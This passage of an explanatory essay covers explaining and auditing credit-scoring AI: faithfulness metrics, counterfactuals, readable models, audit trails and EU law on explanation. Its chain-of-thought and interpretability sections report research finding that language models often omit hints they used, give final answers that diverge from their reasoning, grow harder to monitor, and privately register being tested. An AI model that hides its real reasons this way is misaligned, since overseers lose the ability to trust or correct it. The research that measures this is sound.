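- **Infidelity** applies to explanations with numbers. It makes many changes to the inputs, compares the change in output that the numbers predict with the real one, and averages the squared errors.

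Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as the credit formula with the added 20-point penalty shows. Suppose one explanation of the applicant's score names only her missed payments, another names only her income, and removing an input means replacing it with the average applicant's value. Her score is 43 points below the average applicant's. Her missed payments alone lower it by 15 points and her income alone by 4, so the missed-payments explanation scores better on sufficiency. But removing her missed payments restores 15 points, while removing her low income restores 24 because it also removes the penalty, so the income explanation scores better on comprehensiveness.

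On the infidelity test, the original formula's weights of 1, −10 and 2 predict every change in the score perfectly. The Shapley shares of −4, −15 and −4 would fail badly if someone applied the test to them directly, because they would predict that an extra thousand euros of income lowers the score by four points. That would misread the shares, because the test is meant for numbers that describe small changes, and Shapley shares describe a distance from a reference.

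This fits Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness is a single idea that leaves several choices open, and that measures of it differ because they make those choices differently. An evaluator has to decide which comparisons to make, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, and should justify those decisions by the setting.

Shanklin and colleagues studied the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse, which list the principal reasons. One US bank has proposed ranking possible notices of a fixed length by a mean Shapley contribution. The study finds that the setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others unresolved. The applicant's figures suggest that the unresolved choices may change which reasons she is given. In a notice with two reasons, missed payments would come first whether the reference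 is the borderline group or the average applicant. With the borderline group, years at address would come second, and income could not appear because it counted in her favour. With the average applicant, income and years at address would tie for second place.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still mislead people about the world. According to *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), popular methods systematically give importance to inputs that are unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose that recorded income includes one-off bonuses, which do not help predict repayment. A model with a separate input for bonuses can subtract them to find people's regular pay. An attribution would then correctly show that a bonus lowers the score, and a reader might wrongly conclude that people with bonuses are worse risks.

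### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant who disputes a loan refusal needs evidence that she should have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular kinds of explanation do not provide this evidence, even if she combines them with common sense.

Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with details x will repay, and let τ be the threshold the lender has chosen. The correct decision by the lender's own standard is to approve if p(x) is above τ. The lender does not know p(x), so it approves if a model's estimate of p(x) is above τ. The decision is wrong if it differs from the correct one.

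The theorem on counterfactuals assumes that the applicant and her counterfactual lie less than a small distance ε apart, and that two people so alike deserve the same decision. Under these assumptions, the model must decide wrongly somewhere within ε of the applicant, because it approves one of the two and refuses the other. The explanation does not reveal which decision is wrong.

The paper illustrates this gap with a counterexample. Each applicant is described by a single number, their true probability of repaying, and the lender wants to approve people at 0.5 or above. The lender's flawed model instead approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that the model would have approved someone just above 0.25. She is right that the model treated two similar people differently, but her refusal was correct and the mistake was to approve the other person.

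For LIME the conclusion is weaker still, and it needs more assumptions:

- More of a certain input, such as income, never lowers the true probability of repayment, but LIME gives that input a negative weight.
- The software varies the inputs independently of one another and stays within ε of the applicant.
- LIME's average squared error is smaller than the variance of that input's weighted contribution.

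This shows only that the model's estimated probability is wrong somewhere nearby. Every decision in the neighbourhood can still be correct, as long as each estimate falls on the right side of τ. A third theorem covers Anchors, a method that explains a decision with an if-then rule. If that rule overlaps enough with a valid reason for the opposite decision, some nearby decision is wrong, but again not necessarily the applicant's.

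Freiesleben and colleagues also tried the methods on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. One refused applicant had asked for 1,344 in credit, and according to the counterfactual, a request for 1,382 would have been approved. LIME also indicated that asking for more would help. This is absurd, and the model was indeed poor. The model, a large decision tree, judged 68.0% of test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70% of the borrowers were good risks. The absurd result is good evidence against the model, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

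The theorems do not cover SHAP, although according to the paper their main conclusion should extend to other methods. They also concern only decisions that are mistaken by the lender's own standard. An explanation showing that a model relied on ethnicity could be grounds for a complaint whatever the applicant's chances of repaying, but the paper does not address such ethical objections. An absurd explanation may still lead a loan officer to review a decision, even if it proves nothing about the case.

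*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that a person who challenges the output of LIME or SHAP is challenging an approximation of the model built by another system. This is true of LIME, but exact Shapley values are calculated from the model's own outputs, so a challenge to them at least concerns the model itself.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trained 100 models by the same procedure and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If her details are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that this model is wrong about her is at least about 30%. The second is an error in the inputs. If one of her recorded missed payments never happened, her score should have been 54, and the bank could defend the refusal only by rejecting its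 own formula. The third is relevant information that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched a black box would amount to the same model, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the person reading it cannot tell when. She also disputed that readable models are necessarily less accurate, and held that a carefully built one often does about as well as a complicated model on tables of meaningful figures, such as credit files.

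Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that her first point is almost true by definition. If a second model explained the first with complete faithfulness, the first would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is persuasive when the explanation is a simplified copy of the whole model, but less so when it answers a narrow question about one decision. A counterfactual explanation, such as that an income of 44,000 euros would have led to approval, can be exactly right even if the rest of the model remains obscure.

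The main reply to Rudin is that accuracy matters and readable models are sometimes less accurate. In Alcarva's comparison, the neural network would correctly rank the defaulter as the greater risk in about 58 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower than logistic regression would. For the lender that means fewer bad loans, and some applicants would get credit that a less accurate model would have refused them.

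Rudin's side can answer that plain logistic regression is not the best readable model available. In the German data, a small tree that used at most three questions per case was right about 73.0% of test cases, against 68.0% for the large one. That seems to support her, but Freiesleben and colleagues chose the large tree as an example of a model that fits its training data too closely, and the gap is ten people out of 200. The result shows only that a bigger model can be worse, which nobody disputes. A lender could settle the matter for its own customers by building the best readable model it can and measuring how much accuracy it gives up. In credit scoring, it seems reasonable to ask this of a lender before it turns to a black box.

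### A language model's own account of its reasoning

No readable formula can do what a large language model does, so the argument for readable models is of little help here. But many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the bank gave the applicant's file to a language model, which refused the loan and wrote that the two missed payments were the reason. She could read that without any training. But the model generates this text in the same way as any other, and nothing guarantees that the missed payments caused the refusal.

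Such an account can be tested by planting an influence and checking whether the text mentions it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to test questions. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. In the bank's case, the hint might be a note in the file that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. If the note changed the decision but the chain of thought included only missed payments, a reader would not learn the real reason.

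*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used another test, deleting single steps from the chains of thought of 16 leading models and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when deleted, and the paper calls such reasoning decorative. The share was higher for some models trained specifically to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it was 54% on a set of school mathematics problems.

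"Decorative" may be too harsh. A model might not need a step because it makes the same point elsewhere, or because the question is easy. One of the paper's tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative, hardly requires written steps. A low figure shows that the model does not depend on the written steps to reach its answer, but the steps may still describe its reasons correctly. The planted hints can reveal cases where they do not.

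METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has argued that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it is not strictly faithful. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing things down, much of its reasoning has to appear in the text. This argument does not extend to a loan decision based on three figures, which a model could easily make without writing anything.

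The final answer a user reads can also differ from the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports this divergence in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. A bank that sent the applicant only the final answer might therefore leave out something the chain of thought had acknowledged. AI agents take many such steps in a row, so it may also be unclear which step was responsible for the outcome.

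A model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's defence depends on problems that a model cannot solve without written reasoning, and there are fewer of these with each generation.

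### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers instead examine the calculations themselves, trying to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. He reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigators increasingly need interpretability to understand unwanted behaviour in current models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

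One of the newer tools translates a model's internal state into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes the model's activations, which are lists of internal numbers, in words, and the second reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the information in the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and they confirmed their findings by other methods.

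The confirmation matters because the training directly rewards only the reconstruction, not whether the descriptions are true or even readable. A fluent sentence about a model's internal state could be wrong in the same way as a fluent chain of thought. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. Until somebody has tested such a tool on credit decisions, a bank would have little reason to base a refusal letter on one.

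Some researchers are more hopeful about explaining the mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early. Much of its pessimism came from InceptionV1, an old image model with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

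He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers would have a much better starting point, but they would still need to trace how thousands of neurons together produced a particular refusal.

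## How an AI system's history is recorded

An explanation of the applicant's score starts from the figures in her file and doesn't show where they came from. To find the source of the two missed payments listed there, someone has to follow records that are linked to one another. Software engineers called this property traceability long before the term appeared in AI ethics guidelines.

### Traceability in software engineering

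ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 is an international standard on how organisations develop, run and retire software. Its latest edition, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), came out in April. Under the standard's definition of traceability, which Rashid Azarang quotes in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, work is traceable to the extent that people can connect its requirements, system parts, tests and tasks with one another, especially each item with its predecessor.

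Suppose the software company's specification says that an unpaid bill counts as a missed payment only if the customer does not dispute it. Programmers write code for this requirement, and testers write a test that includes a disputed bill. If the company records which code and test belong to the requirement, anyone who later changes the code knows which test to repeat. Without that record, the company would have very little traceability, even if it kept all three documents.

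SEBoK's *Traceability (glossary)* (2025), part of an online reference work for systems engineers, gives an older definition from a 1998 engineering guide. It covers only relationships between products of the development process, so it excludes a system's decisions, such as refusing a loan. Under AI ethics guidelines, people should also be able to follow a decision back through the system that produced it. Colantonio's *Traceability*, a short reference entry, accordingly describes "one principle, two souls": tracking the data, processes and artefacts that go into a model, and monitoring the model after deployment.

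This is close to the difference between a development record and an event log, though monitoring often concerns a model's average performance, while the applicant needs an entry about one decision. Developers write the development record, partly by hand, and add to it with each release. The system generates the event log automatically, adding an entry whenever it does something, so the log can run to millions of entries. In the credit example, the software company holds most of the development record and the bank holds the event log, so an investigator needs help from both.

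### What goes into the record at each stage

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, lists what organisations should record about these models. Most of the list also applies to a credit formula.

The record begins with the data and should include, for each part of a dataset, the source, the method of collection and the licence or contract that permits its use. For the credit formula, someone also had to label each old loan as repaid or not. A loan that a customer paid off eight months late could be labelled either way, and the choice affects what the formula learns. Developers then clean the data by removing duplicates and incomplete files. The dataset should get a new version number after each change, so that later entries can specify exactly which version they refer to.

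An entry for a training run lists the dataset version, the code version and the settings. For a neural network, the settings include the number of passes through the data and the seed, a number that starts the random number generator. The entry should also include a hash of the finished model, a short string that software calculates from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different string. The entry also lists test results, along with which data the testers used and which weaknesses they knew about.

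Ojewale and colleagues particularly emphasise human decisions, which they want in the same record as the technical entries rather than in email. They distinguish approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose) and attestations, such as a statement that a licence covers the data. Each entry records who made the decision, the reasons, the version concerned and any conditions. Engineers call the approved version a baseline, which ISO's published final draft of the 2026 standard defines as a formally approved version fixed at a specific time.

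When the system goes live, the record should show which version is running where, since when, and with what settings, including the bank's cut-off of 50. It should also list the people who may change the cut-off. From then on, the event log records the inputs, the output, the time and the versions in use. To limit the privacy risk, the log can store a hash and a redacted summary of each request, while the full text is kept in more secure storage.

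The record of each change to an AI system should include the reason for the change, new test results, a new approval and a link to the previous version. The record of a complaint should include when somebody noticed the problem, who looked into it, what evidence they used and what they decided. EU law requires only some of these records.

### A data error in the credit example

The software company supplied the bank with a data-preparation program as well as the formula. The program counts each applicant's missed payments in the bank's payment files. In release 7, a programmer changed how it reads bills, and it began to count disputed bills as missed payments. One of the applicant's two missed payments was a phone bill she had disputed.

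She complains, and an investigator goes through the following entries.

| Entry | Kept by | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring event | Bank | Inputs of 38, 2 and 3, a score of 44, the cut-off of 50, the time, and the use of release 7 |
| List of bills behind the count | Bank | Which two bills the program counted |
| Status of those bills on that day | Bank | The applicant had disputed one of them |
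| Definition of a missed payment in the training data | Software company | The formula learned its weights from data that left disputed bills out |
| History of changes to the program | Software company | Release 7 began to count disputed bills |
| Installation date of release 7 | Bank | Which other decisions the error may have affected |

The investigator can then run release 6 on the same bills. It finds one missed payment, so the score is 20 + 38 − 10 + 6 = 54, and the bank should have approved the loan.

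The formula's ten-point penalty comes from data that counted a payment as missed only if the bill was undisputed, so applying it to disputed bills gives the input a meaning it did not have in training. People who dispute their bills may also be a credit risk, as the bank might argue, but the formula cannot support that claim.

Small gaps in the records could have made this discovery impossible. If the event log had contained only the number 2, nobody could have told which bills it stood for. If the bank's payment files had shown only each bill's current status, the dispute might have disappeared from them once the phone company settled it. Without the program's version number in the scoring event, the investigator would have had to work out from the installation date which release had counted her bills.

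The bank can also use the full set of entries to find other applicants who were wrongly rejected. Each wrongly counted bill lowers an applicant's score by ten points, so anyone who had one disputed bill and scored at least 40 but less than 50 under release 7 should also have been approved. The company can also examine why it released the program. If it had linked its definition of a missed payment to a test with a disputed bill, and had repeated that test, release 7 would have failed it.

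### Datasheets, cards and provenance graphs

Outsiders usually see only a summary of such records, if they see anything. A datasheet describes a dataset's origin, contents, purpose and limitations. A model card, a format that researchers at Google proposed in 2019, gives similar information about a model under headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". System cards cover a whole system, and developers of large language models often use them to publish safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to their models.

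Ojewale and colleagues object that these documents are snapshots, compiled by hand around the time of a release. A model card for the credit formula could have been accurate when the company published it and would still be accurate now, because release 7 did not change the formula, but it would not help the applicant.

Engineers also have tools that automatically record the settings and results of each training run. These records contain much more technical detail than a card but often omit who approved a change and why.

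A provenance graph shows what each item was derived from. In PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, the nodes are entities (such as files), activities (such as calculations) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). Arrows connect each entity to the activity that generated it and each activity to the entities it used. In the credit example, one path runs from the refusal letter to the score of 44, then to the count of two missed payments, then to the phone bill and release 7. Following the arrows backwards from release 7 leads to every score that depended on it. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Mora-Cantallops and colleagues have reviewed traceability tools for AI, including some built on PROV, and set out minimal requirements for a traceable model.

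Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, argue for applying this approach to whole chains of systems. They observe that accountability research had focused on the inner workings of algorithms and paid less attention to the data flowing between systems. They want records of a decision's inputs, type and consequences, both when people design a system and when it runs. The credit example supports their case, since the formula worked correctly and the fault was in the program that supplied its data.

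### How chained hashes reveal an altered entry

A record is poor evidence if its owner can edit it secretly. For example, a bank employee who wanted to hide the error could change "release 7" to "release 6" in the applicant's entry, making it look as if the old, correct program had counted her bills.

An audit trail, as Ojewale and colleagues use the term, is a chronological list of events in which later edits can be detected. Each entry includes a hash that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. A simplified version replaces the hash with a check number, calculated by multiplying the previous check number by 3, adding the numbers in the new entry and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 10.

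| Entry | Sum of its numbers | Calculation | Check number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank installs release 7 | 7 | 3 × 10 + 7 = 37 | 37 |
| 2. The applicant scores 44 under release 7 | 44 + 7 = 51 | 3 × 37 + 51 = 162 | 62 |
| 3. The next applicant scores 63 under release 7 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 3 × 62 + 70 = 256 | 56 |

The employee changes the 7 in entry 2 to a 6. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 3 × 37 + 50 = 161, so the check number should be 61, but the trail has 62. If the employee replaces the 62 with 61, entry 3 no longer fits, because 3 × 61 + 70 = 253 gives 53 and the trail has 56. To hide one change, the employee has to recalculate every later check number as well.

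The toy version is easy to cheat. Changing the 7 to a 6 and the 44 to a 45 leaves the sum at 51, and nothing shows. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. Ojewale and colleagues use it in a small open-source program they wrote to show that the idea works:

hₙ = SHA-256(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

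Here hₙ is the hash of entry n, and the first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier hash. The program's verifier recalculates the whole chain and reports whether everything matches, how many entries it checked and the position of the first mismatch, if there is one.

Someone with full control of the file can still get around this by changing an entry and recalculating all the hashes after it, which a computer does in moments. A plain chain also cannot confirm that nobody has cut the trail short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can do so. If someone deletes the last hundred entries, the rest still form a valid chain.

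The remedy in both cases is to put something out of the insider's reach. If the bank had sent the latest check number, 56, to an outside party, a rewritten chain ending in 53 would reveal the employee's tampering. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services, digital signatures from each organisation that writes to the trail, or a ledger held by a neutral party.

Hashes cannot show whether an entry was true when somebody made it, or whether somebody left an event out. The count of two missed payments was wrong from the start, yet the chain containing it would still be intact. The researchers also concede that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the trail to establish which version was live, what instructions it had and who had approved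 it. It would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice.

The format lets a computer check some rules. For example, an organisation could require an approval entry before any entry that puts a version into use, and software could flag every deployment that lacks one.

### What model cards contain in practice

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared what ethics guidelines ask developers to document with what model cards include. They collected 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. They picked the cards at random, five from 22 that the earlier studies had praised and five from those of the 30 models trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. In three rounds of reading and coding, they listed 43 requirements and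 marked which sources contained each one.

None of the ten cards had any information on explainability. The list has two requirements on this topic: how and for whom the model generates explanations, and how their quality was tested. Nearly all of the guidelines and frameworks include the first requirement.

The cards did little better on traceability. No card described how, where and when the developers had obtained and processed the training data, although five of the ten did provide data. None explained how its developers log changes to the model or the data, or how they log what users do with the model. At most, cards gave version numbers and dates. All ten gave some information on the quality of the training data, the testing or the results, and nine stated the model's intended uses. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards covered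 11.

Ten cards is a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from every card on the site, finding none with information on explainability would be compatible with as many as a quarter of all cards having some. They were not drawn that way, but half were selected in a way that favoured good documentation, which makes the result more striking. A more serious limit is that a card is a public summary. All the cards referred readers to other documents, and a developer may keep excellent internal records that it never publishes. The study does establish that a company choosing one of these models could not have learned from the card whether the model's outputs can be explained. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may treat cards as marketing.

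### What software platforms record by default

Azarang's study examines what the tools that produce internal records are built to record. It concerns software development in which AI agents write much of the code and people decide what goes into use. An agent's behaviour depends on its code, but also on the model version, the instructions, the tools the agent may use, the sources it consults and various settings, each of which can change while the code stays the same.

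The study began with a case in which a company's delivery process had approved a release based on fourteen test records. The field for the tested version was empty in all fourteen.

Azarang then checked the documentation of 47 platforms to see whether their standard records include a hash of the whole combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. Twenty of the platforms were general tools for testing and releasing software, and 27 were for running AI models and agents. None included such a hash by default, though two offered a partial version as an option.

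Of the 27 AI platforms, 16 keep numbered versions instead. These numbers are useful, but what they refer to can change. On one platform, a deployed version stays fixed, but a customer can change a separate routing rule to send requests to a different model without creating a new version. A hash of the whole combination would no longer match after that change. AI platforms are also less likely to record approvals. By default, 8 of the 27 record who approved a release and when, compared with 13 of the 20 general tools.

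The second part of the study examined 30 public software projects. Fifteen use tools that attach a signed statement to a release, so that outsiders can check which process built it. Azarang could confirm the whole link from the published file to the statement for five of these projects, and found it incomplete for two. He could not judge the other eight, mostly because their releases contained only source code and no finished program to check.

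Azarang worked alone and used AI models for the grading, though they graded each platform twice, the second time without access to the first results. The two passes agreed on the central question for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the second pass alone also found no platform with such a hash by default. Documentation may differ from what a platform does. Azarang expects the finding to become outdated as standards develop and plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

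The gap matters less for simple systems. If the model, instructions and tools are all fixed in the source code, a hash of that code is enough, as Azarang points out. The bank could cover its formula, cut-off and data-preparation program this way, but not an agent that calls another company's model over the internet.

### What breaks a record

Records often stop at the edge of an organisation. Singh and colleagues observe that people usually can't see what happens to data once it crosses a technical or administrative boundary. Suppose the phone company had reported the applicant's unpaid bill to a credit agency, which passed it on to the bank, and the note about the dispute was lost on the way. The count would be wrong even though the bank's records were complete and its program was correct. The bank would also not know the conditions under which the phone company had collected the data, which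 matters because data protection law limits the purposes for which the bank may use it.

A bank that builds on another company's language model rarely gets to see the training data. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the bank at least record the model's exact version, its licence and the documentation it used to choose the model. They propose signed pointers for histories that companies do not want to share. The supplier publishes a reference to an entry in its own audit trail, along with a hash. An auditor can later check that the entry exists and is unchanged, and the supplier does not have to open its files to every customer.

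Suppliers also change their models. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. DeepSeek used the model name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. If the bank's log recorded only that "deepseek-chat" had assessed an application, the release could have been any of the ten. All nine companies offer dated or otherwise versioned names, which narrow the possibilities, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to.

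Even when a supplier gives a model a precise name, outsiders have to trust that the name is accurate, because none of the nine companies lets them verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the published safety tests. A supplier can also change the standing instructions, filters or routing around a model without changing the model itself. Customers might try to detect such changes by testing the model regularly, but six of the nine companies have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

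This is not technically necessary. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can confirm that today's version is identical to last year's. The study relied on public information, so its results would not show better terms that a large bank might negotiate in a private contract. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited it.

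Some runs cannot be repeated exactly. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. A user can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature parameter to 0, or can fix the seed used to generate the random choices. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings reduce variation only within one version of a model and do not keep that version in service.

Small differences can remain even when the version is the same, because computers round numbers. In the usual format, adding 1 to ten million billion and then subtracting ten million billion gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The chips that run neural networks split sums into many parts and do not always combine them in the same order. The effect is usually negligible, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.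 Training has the same problem on a larger scale, so the same data and settings can produce slightly different parameters.

The credit formula gives 44 every time for the inputs 38, 2 and 3. A language model may produce a different output when it is run again, so its event log has to contain the output itself. The development record likewise needs the trained parameters as well as the training procedure, because repeating the training may produce different parameters.

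## Legal duties to explain a decision to the person affected

The bank and the software company hold the records of the applicant's case, and she can see almost none of them unless a law entitles her to an explanation. Three EU laws might give her that right: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. They apply in different circumstances and do not always place the duty on the same company. The GDPR is the oldest of the three, and two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) have settled much of what it requires.

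### The GDPR's articles on automated decisions

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, places most of its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. In the credit example, the bank is the controller. The software company owes the applicant no explanation under the GDPR because it sold a formula and never handled her file.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

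Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require the controller to give people information about the use of their data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, such as the income an applicant enters on a bank's form, and article 14 applies when it gets the data from somebody else. Under article 15, the applicant can ask for the information at any time, and the bank normally has a month to reply. All three articles have the same wording on automated decisions. The controller must disclose that it makes them, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe their significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

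Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but none of these articles uses the word "explanation" in connection with a decision.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and they expected this to be hard to do for neural networks.

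Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people a right to be informed about an automated system but not a right to the reasons for a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation but is not binding, and lawmakers considered adding one to the binding safeguards but left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide information around the time it gets the data, which is usually before there is any decision to explain, so that information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they read it the same way.

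The applicant would then have received a notice that the bank scores income, missed payments and years at an address, and that missed payments lower the score. She would not have learned her own score, 44, or what had lowered it.

Other lawyers answered that information is hardly meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest the decision. Not all courts adopted this view. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, mentions rulings by the Amsterdam court of appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court that required companies to disclose only the weights a system applies across all cases. He points out that these general weights can mislead. A model may give income half the weight in general, while one person is refused because of their credit history.

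### When a score is itself a decision

A duty that applies only to automated decisions is easy to avoid if one company calculates a score and another makes the decision, because each can say that the duty belongs to the other.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

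The judges held that article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produces it is making an automated decision.

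The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic of the score to the applicant, and the lender generally could not, because it does not have that information. The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception in article 22 applies, which is a much heavier consequence for SCHUFA than having to explain its scores.

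The judges did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly qualifies, but one that treats the score as one consideration among several might not. It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies when one company both produces the score and makes the decision. In the invented case, the software compares 44 with 50 and sends the letter, so the bank makes an automated decision on any reading. If a loan officer instead signed every letter but almost never departed from the score, the applicant could argue that the score was the real decision, as in the SCHUFA case. But the CJEU was closing a gap that arose because three parties were involved, and the bank could reply that here there are only two. The applicant's better argument would probably be that the officer's signature is a formality.

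Following the ruling, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment had worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

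An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, and the ruling became final. The company then gave CK nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done its duty. CK went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the company's answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

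The CJEU started from the phrase "meaningful information", which varies between the GDPR's language versions. Some use a word meaning useful or relevant, others one meaning important, and the German and English words can also mean easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also reasoned that the right to contest an automated decision falls short of its purpose if people cannot first understand the reasons for the decision. Citing recital 71 in support, they concluded that article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

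This settles the old dispute largely in favour of Goodman and Flaxman. Wachter and her colleagues were correct that a recital cannot create a right, but the judges used the recital to interpret an article. However, the right still applies only to automated decisions and covers less than the expert had proposed.

The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. The release adds that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

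The judges were referring to a complex formula. The invented formula has three inputs and uses only addition and multiplication, so a letter showing it with the applicant's own figures might be the clearest explanation available. The ruling does not prevent a bank from sending such a letter.

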